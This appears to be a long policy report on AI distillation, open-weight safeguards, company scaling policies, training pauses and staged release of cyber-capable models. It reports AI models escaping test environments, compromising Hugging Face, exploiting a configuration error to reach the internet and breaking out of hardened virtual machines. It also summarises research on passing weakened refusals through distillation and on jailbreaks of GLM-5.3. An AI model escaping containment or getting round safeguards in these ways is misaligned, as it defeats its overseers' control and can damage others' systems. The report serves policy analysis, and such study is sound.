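Skills seem to follow the same rule. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that had learned to count them, when both were the same Qwen model. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family barely differed from its control, scoring 9.5% against 9.3%.

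Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) changed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt it had trained on, but only 13% with no prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

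In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this. With about 26,000 examples, a student model named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time when they trained the smallest possible adapter, and 3% of the time when they trained every weight. But more examples strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them to show it. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a large training run would have none.

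### Bad traits pass too

The channel that passes on a preference for cats can also pass on unsafe behaviour. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' refusals by varying amounts, then trained students from the same starting models on the teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. With the most weakened teacher, the Qwen student complied with 60 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 6 for a student of the normal teacher. The Llama 2 student complied with 33, compared with 2. The Llama 2 teacher had to be weakened more than the Qwen teacher before its student changed much. When the Llama 2 teacher complied with 45 of the requests, its student still complied with only 5.

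Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether both bad and good behaviour pass from teacher models to the students trained on their answers. They trained teachers to give bad advice in one narrow area, had them answer ordinary requests, and filtered out any answers that looked harmful. A Llama model that had given harmful but coherent answers 6.7% of the time did so 58% of the time after training on the teachers' text, and 72% when it could also learn from the teachers' full probabilities. When the requests were mathematics problems, the figures were 26% and 32%. Well-behaved teachers answering ordinary requests brought badly behaved students almost back to normal, whereas the students of bad teachers picked up only part of their teachers' misbehaviour.

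This is the best evidence for the hope that safety spreads with copying, but it applies to a narrow case. The teacher and student shared a starting model, whereas a company that distils Claude or GPT into its own base model doesn't have the original's starting weights. The risk is greater for open models, because anyone can alter one and publish harmless-looking data from it. If a developer then trains the same base model on that data, its model may acquire the alteration.

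Ordinary text may pass more of a teacher model's traits to an unrelated model than numbers do. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models were trained on only the correct answers. The students then faced workplace decisions in which one option would put people at risk. A smaller Qwen student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite, a model from a different family, the figures were 52% and 28%.

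The difference remained when another model rewrote all the answers. It shrank by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite when the 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have chosen differently were left out. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still did worse than students of the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples cut harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students tested. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost none of it.

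Students of the two teachers showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests, but the teachers themselves refused at about the same rate, so this doesn't settle whether refusals transfer. A distilled copy of a careful model may make somewhat more cautious decisions than its developer intended, but it can't be counted on to refuse.

### What the leading open models refuse

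Tests of released models show what safeguards users encounter, but not where those safeguards came from. The American agencies' September advisory named Z.ai and DeepSeek among the companies distilling American models. But both companies also do their own post-training, and outsiders don't know how much of their models' behaviour came from distillation.

CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks in which testers asked it to build a working attack on a browser engine without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

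SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, got a starker result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly reacts to openly stated bad intentions, as CAISI's contrast suggests. In AISI's cyber tests, safeguards hardly interfered with either GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused occasionally and inconsistently, mostly when a task involved reverse-engineering a program.

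Part of the gap with American models comes from filters that run outside the weights. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on and the open models without any, because someone running an open model at home would use it that way. A student model that perfectly copied a closed model's refusals would still lack those filters.

These tests also measure only what people can get by prompting. People with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

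### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can build some protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Filtering leaves a model with much less dangerous knowledge to extract than refusal training, which doesn't remove what the model has learned. Gudibande and colleagues found that modest fine-tuning mainly draws on knowledge from pre-training, which is a reason to expect filtering to last longer than refusals.

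Filtering has limits, too. Someone who has the missing documents can train the model on them or put them in a prompt. Filtering also works better for biology, where help depends heavily on specialised facts, than for cyberattacks, which require much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing software.

How a copy is made determines whether it keeps the protection of data filtering. A fine-tuned copy of the filtered weights still lacks the missing knowledge until someone supplies it. If a copier distils the filtered model into a different base model, the filtered model can't pass on the missing knowledge, but the copy keeps whatever its own base model had already learned. A model trained from scratch has no protection unless its developer filters the data. Filtering therefore also relies on there being few developers, because someone looking for dangerous help can download the most capable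 unfiltered model.

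## What happens to evaluations and company safety thresholds when rivals can match the model?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model before release can still withhold it. The leading companies have therefore adopted policies under which they test each new model for dangerous capabilities and, if it crosses a set threshold, add safeguards or stop.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing the idea with METR that year. One aim was to make safeguards urgent. If a company states in its policy that training a model with a certain ability is unsafe without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to finish those protections on time.

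Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, a model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the matching protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so the company was supposed to wait if the protections weren't ready.

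A company can hold back only its own models, so doing this protects the public only if nobody else offers the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic knew this from the start and hoped to use evidence from its tests to persuade other companies and governments to act too, according to its February post on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). That is feasible if the other developers are few and willing to listen. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that now have one, but somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded model has made no such commitment.

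### More models, more gaps in testing

Suppose each model has a probability m of escaping testing, independently of the others. The probability that testing covers all n models is:

P(all tested) = (1 − m)ⁿ

With m at 5%, the results are:

| Number of models | Chance that testing covers all of them | Expected number of untested models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 15 | 46% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 8% | 2.5 |
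| 103 | 0.5% | 5.2 |

The rows for 15 and 103 models match two forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*: 15 new models near the frontier each year, and a low estimate of 103 models in total above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Full coverage is therefore hard even at the frontier, and almost impossible for a fixed capability that many developers can reach. To keep the chance at 77% with fifty models, the escape rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

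A developer that skips tests probably skips them for all its models. If ten developers make five models each and each developer has a 5% chance of testing nothing, the chance that every model gets tested is 60%, compared with 8% if each model had an independent 5% chance of going untested. The expected number of untested models is still 2.5, because each developer that skips testing leaves five models untested. A 5% rate is probably too low for newcomers with small budgets and no safety staff.

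Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. AISI and CAISI, for example, both tested the open-weight GLM-5.2. Governments can learn from such tests what is in circulation, but a bad result can't stop a release once the weights are out.

### Results that go out of date

A test measures a model as it was on the day of the test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of post-training improvements. If frontier compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute increases fourfold in about six months, so the two triggers come due at about the same time. The post-training interval was originally three months. Anthropic once missed that deadline by three days, and lengthened the interval because frequent deadlines left too little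 time for thorough work.

A company can follow such a schedule for a model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, other people can post-train the model without the company ever hearing of it. NovaSky's fine-tuning shows how quickly an evaluation result can become obsolete. If a safety threshold had been set at 40% on the AIME mathematics test, Alibaba's original Qwen model would have stayed well below it, but the version NovaSky trained for under $450 would have crossed it. Similar training could make a model better at cyberattacks, because a program can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check a mathematics answer. Full-scale developers make such gains too, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 through post-training alone.

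One remedy is a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy required tests that would give warning while a model was still below the danger level by a factor of six in effective compute. The company replaced this with a looser requirement in 2024 because it couldn't predict with any confidence how much a given margin would cover. For an open-weight model, the margin would have to allow for anything anyone might do to the weights for years after release.

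Some tests are too slow even for the developer. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't rule out serious risk, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

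Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already create. Once a rival offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, an attacker can switch to the rival's model after a refusal. A company that holds back its own model then prevents little harm, but it still loses revenue, and honest users lose the model's benefits.

The argument is sound for a single release but can go wrong over many. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the total risk of some catastrophe by 5% over the level before it:

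R₁₀ = R₀ × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 × R₀

The total rises 63%, although no developer adds more than 5%. A yearly risk of 1% would become 1.63%. Each developer measures its own effect from a level that earlier releases have already raised, so the permitted risk rises with each release. A fixed limit of 10% above the original risk would have stopped the second release, which brings the total increase to 10.25%.

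The ratchet works only if each release adds something, such as more skill, a lower price or weaker safeguards. If the ten models were interchangeable, the first would add nearly all the risk.

Even when their models are interchangeable, two cautious companies can both release because each expects the other to. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if neither releases and 3% if one or both do. Each company expects the other to release, so it puts its own marginal risk at zero. Both release, and the public faces two extra percentage points of risk that neither company counts as its own. It therefore matters a great deal whether a policy lets a company cite a release it expects from a rival or only one that has already happened.

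### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the implied commitment to pause. The company cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said it couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone, and noted that the research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers to be not currently possible.

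Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes ASL-3 protections. Much of what the old policy required for more capable models, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, is now only a recommendation.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes two situations in which it will still delay a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or is linked to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second,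 if all competitors that have such models, or are about to have them, can make a strong safety case themselves, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

Both commitments weaken as the number of capable developers grows. Evidence that nobody else is close becomes harder to find, and a single careless competitor cancels the second commitment. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of having strong precautions, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three competitors and 35% with ten. The appendix doesn't require a delay when Anthropic has no clear lead and some competitor is careless, which is also when a pause would hurt the company most.

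Later versions haven't restored the old promise. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, keeps this freedom, and in it the company says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The policy puts some limits on marginal-risk arguments. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the risk report. The company also has to report the absolute level of risk. This would reveal the 63% rise, but the policy doesn't set a level at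 which Anthropic must stop.

### Was the change justified?

Williams and Freund, who assessed the new policy for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, were at first rather negative about it. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and admitting high risk in a published report won't get the same attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything. If collective action is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. It could also have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

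Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old promise had never been unconditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. The 2024 version widened this to any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody follows. They reason that keeping the promise would have forced Anthropic to fall behind or use the policy's escape clause, and that the clause would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk.

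They also value the new risk reports, which cover some internal models, and the public roadmap of safety goals, although Anthropic largely grades itself on both. Events since then support both views. In February, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its outside bug hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own comparison, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment.

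Their defence is persuasive on honesty but weaker on incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to justify any decision to lower its standards in response to a competitor. It now starts from a lower standard, which it raises if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The evidence about competitors will usually be unclear, and that uncertainty now favours going ahead, whereas under the old policy it favoured caution.

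### How other companies treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable protection. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It recommends some protections for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

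| Policy | What must be true of rivals | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | Extreme emergency only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and some competitor lacks a strong safety case | Go ahead with a highly capable model | Report absolute risk; board and trust approve if marginal risk is a major reason |
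| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Relax safeguards in that area | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public notice; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant organisations don't adopt similar protections | Not adopt some of its own recommended protections | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. It requires a confirmed case, so two companies can't each justify relaxing their safeguards by citing what the other might do. Safeguards could still ratchet down, because ten successive relaxations could each fall short of a "meaningful" rise in risk.

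### Rich competitors and cheap copiers

Most of these clauses address a race among a few rich laboratories, which is a different problem from hundreds of groups copying last year's model. If Anthropic and four other companies could build frontier models and nobody could copy them, Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause would be as strong as it is now, because any of the four could overtake it. If Anthropic instead led by two years while many groups copied its old models, its appendix would still require it to delay a highly capable model until the model was safe.

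Release dates also suggest that the pressure comes mainly from other large laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and still scored lower. Delaying a release slows anyone who planned to distil the new model, but not a competitor that trains independently.

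Cheap copying does more damage to the protections that Anthropic kept. The company promises to maintain its weapons classifiers whatever others do, but an attacker can avoid them once an open-weight model gives equally good help. The classifiers are most useful before that happens. Afterward, they still reject some questions from legitimate biologists but stop fewer attackers. The policy doesn't specify what Anthropic should do then.

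Only one of Anthropic's changes dealt directly with copying. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, because none of them had reached a dangerous threshold. This makes sense if the copy stays only as capable as the original, since a copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too. But a competitor could still use the copy to help build a stronger model.

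OpenAI's clause could apply to either problem but works better for the race. Staying "more protective" than a rival laboratory with good filters is demanding, whereas almost any protection is more than that of an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed. Google DeepMind's clause has a similar weakness unless the company decides that small copiers aren't "relevant", because with enough copiers somebody will always lack similar protections.

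### Companies still pause

Competition does not make restraint impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyber ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

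OpenAI paused again a month later, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI then moved frontier training into environments without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company told its own models to attack these defences, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

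Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reported that at the end of November the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but it did so even though no rule required it.

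These pauses were short compared with the capability lag. Open-weight models take four months on average to catch up. OpenAI's September stop lasted 11 days, about a tenth of that time, and a six-week pause is about a third. A leading company can pause for that long without letting copiers catch up. It is still unknown whether it could withstand a year-long pause if a safety problem took that long to solve.

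Most of the pauses also followed accidents with the company's own models. If an OpenAI model breaks into another company's systems, OpenAI gets the blame, and the harm is just as great even if competitors have equally skilled models. The marginal-risk argument hardly applies to such accidents, though it applies much better to misuse, where a criminal can choose between suppliers. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that companies will pause to contain their own systems, but weaker evidence that they will withhold a capability others already sell.

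OpenAI and Anthropic both want rules that would bind their competitors too. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he might seek a joint voluntary pause, although Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but now thinks the industry has to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law to regulate the pace.

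Amodei also believes that a careful company can improve others by example. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that leads in order to set an example also pushes others to race. Even if Amodei is right, the method works only on companies that compete for the same staff and customers, so a small group copying an old model has little reason to follow the example.

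### Evaluations as early warning

Evaluations can still be useful when no company is able to keep a capability out of circulation. If a frontier model shows a dangerous ability and open-weight models usually follow within months, the test result tells defenders roughly how long they have. Full coverage is then unnecessary, because one good test of one of the first capable models is enough. The probability that testing covers at least one of n models is:

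P(at least one tested) = 1 − mⁿ

If each of five models independently has a 50% chance of escaping testing, there is a 97% chance that at least one will escape. That chance rises with the number of models.

How much warning defenders get depends on the speed of the test:

W = p + L − d

Here p is the time from the start of testing to the model's release, L is the capability lag, and d is the time needed to finish the test and publish the result. If testing starts one month before release, the result is published half a month later, and the lag is four months, defenders get four and a half months of warning before the open-weight model appears. The results of a laboratory study that started at the same time but took eight months would come three months after the open-weight model appeared. Quick tests are therefore useful as early warnings even when they are too crude to settle whether a release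 is safe.

Cyber ability is a good candidate for this use. AISI measured a jump in April 2026 and estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, so defenders who applied that lag would have prepared for comparable open models between August and November. AISI had doubts about whether open models would repeat the jump, so the dates were a reason to start fixing software early rather than a firm forecast.

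An alarm also depends on companies publishing what they find. Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, so a capability described only there could reach open-weight models before the next report. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this delay by requiring a separate analysis whenever the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

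Governments may not act on the warning. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would bring companies and governments to agree on the danger, but it concedes that this mostly didn't happen. Its own uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds made the case less convincing to others. OpenAI's finding about Astra was also tentative, but the company immediately began monitoring that model more strictly, because it could do so without persuading anyone else.

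## What does a staged release buy, and for how long?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can stage the release, giving the model to a limited group first and to more people later, so that others can prepare in between. For example, a software company with early access can repair flaws in its own products before criminals can use the same model to search for them. This head start lasts until somebody else supplies the same ability. The developer doesn't control when that happens, but it is likely to happen sooner when many other developers are close behind.

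### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news stories and mass-produce spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters that day, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. In the meantime, it gave larger versions to a few universities that were studying misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

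The two Brown University students who rebuilt the full model put their copy online on 22 August, so for the 75 days before its last stage, OpenAI was withholding a model whose equivalent anyone could download. The students argued that many others could rebuild the model, and that publishing would help defenders because large language models were the best detectors of machine-written text. On 20 August, OpenAI had said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

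In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on detection alone. OpenAI concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible, since two other groups had adopted similar staged releases. Critics thought the danger had been hype from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science.

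The lack of misuse doesn't settle the argument, because it could mean either that the careful release worked or that the model was harmless. GPT-2 was also a poor test of staging, since there was little defenders could do with the extra months. They could improve detectors of machine-generated text, but no software update could stop readers from believing fake news.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

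Software flaws suit a staged release better because developers can repair them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. The company gave it only to Project Glasswing, a group of about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

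Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and had reached these totals by 22 May:

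| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| Proved real | 1,587 |
| Proved both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked first, because a few maintainers preferred to get them directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6%. Anthropic said that most reports were recent and that it was probably missing some patches, but conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lack of patches weird and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details outsiders need to judge its results.

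Other closed models soon followed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, though it was weaker than Mythos at building attacks in CAISI's tests. By mid-August, the public could also use Claude Fable 5. Baptista and Chen, in Reuters, describe the restricted Mythos model at that time as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

A filtered model is less useful to attackers than Mythos was to Glasswing's members, so these releases shortened the members' head start but may not have ended it. The more important date is when attackers could get similar ability without effective filters.

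### Could small open models find the same flaws?

Some researchers argued that attackers already had it. Within days of the announcement, Fort's company AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, tested cheap models on the examples Anthropic had published. All eight models in one test, most of them open-weight, detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder to detect. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

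AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It cut out the relevant piece of code and explained what the code did, so the models didn't have to search a whole operating system. When AISLE asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, it also told the models which of the system's protections were missing. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this help as its main objection to sceptics who relied on the test. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish, but argues that good software can narrow down where a cheap model has to look.

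Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which models got less help. The security company gave five models the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. The three leading closed models in the test also failed, so the result is better evidence of the difficulty of searching than of a weakness specific to open models.

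The same model can perform much better when it has more context. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, cites the original experiments for CyberGym, a benchmark in which models have to trigger known flaws. In those experiments, one model's success rate rose from 3.5% to 17.1% as it got more information about each flaw.

Small models also raise many false alarms. AISLE showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. At the overall rate of two in three, a model that checked 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would raise about 666 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function looked almost the same as the flawed one. By comparison, 91% of the serious Mythos findings that people checked were real.

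These tests suggest the restriction kept less from experts than from novices. In April, a skilled attacker who already suspected a particular piece of code could get useful analysis from a free model. Someone without that skill needed a model that could search on its own and turn what it found into a working attack, and no open model was known to do that.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

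Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since both use the same base model, and says that cyber ability developed faster than the company had expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so the gain was not a complete surprise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the model became better at building attacks than Z.ai had intended because training rewarded it for exploiting flaws.

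Z.ai published these results, using the name Mythos 5 for Anthropic's model in its announcement and Fable 5 in the model card:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks built within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

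GLM-5.3 matched the leaders at triggering known flaws but was well behind them at building attacks. The ExploitBench figures look credible, because CAISI also measured 32% for Kimi K3 and had given GLM-5.2 a slightly lower score than Z.ai did. On that test, GLM-5.3 scored within three points of the 57% CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview.

The two-week delay could have only a limited effect. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June under a licence that allows almost any use, so another well-equipped group could have trained the same base for the same skills without GLM-5.3. It would have had to build its own practice environments, as Z.ai had done partly with AI agents. Two weeks was also very little time to repair flaws. On 18 August, noze found 2,436 flaws listed in Z.ai's public register, most of them submitted by Chinese security firms and universities. Z.ai had disclosed only 53.

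Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement does not apply to an attacker who runs the model privately. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its caution was justified, but the finding fits what other testers later reported.

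GLM-5.3 may not be equivalent to Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If GLM-5.3 trails by the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured, counting back from August puts it level with the models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

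Estimates of this kind can also go out of date within weeks. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. DeepLearning.AI cites this as a sign that alarm about open models may be exaggerated, but GLM-5.3 had already overtaken Kimi K3 by a wide margin on the same benchmark. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight candidate took less than three months.

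### How much of the time is useful?

Defenders can't use the whole head start, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users have installed the fix. The useful time is:

T = L − (f + r + i)

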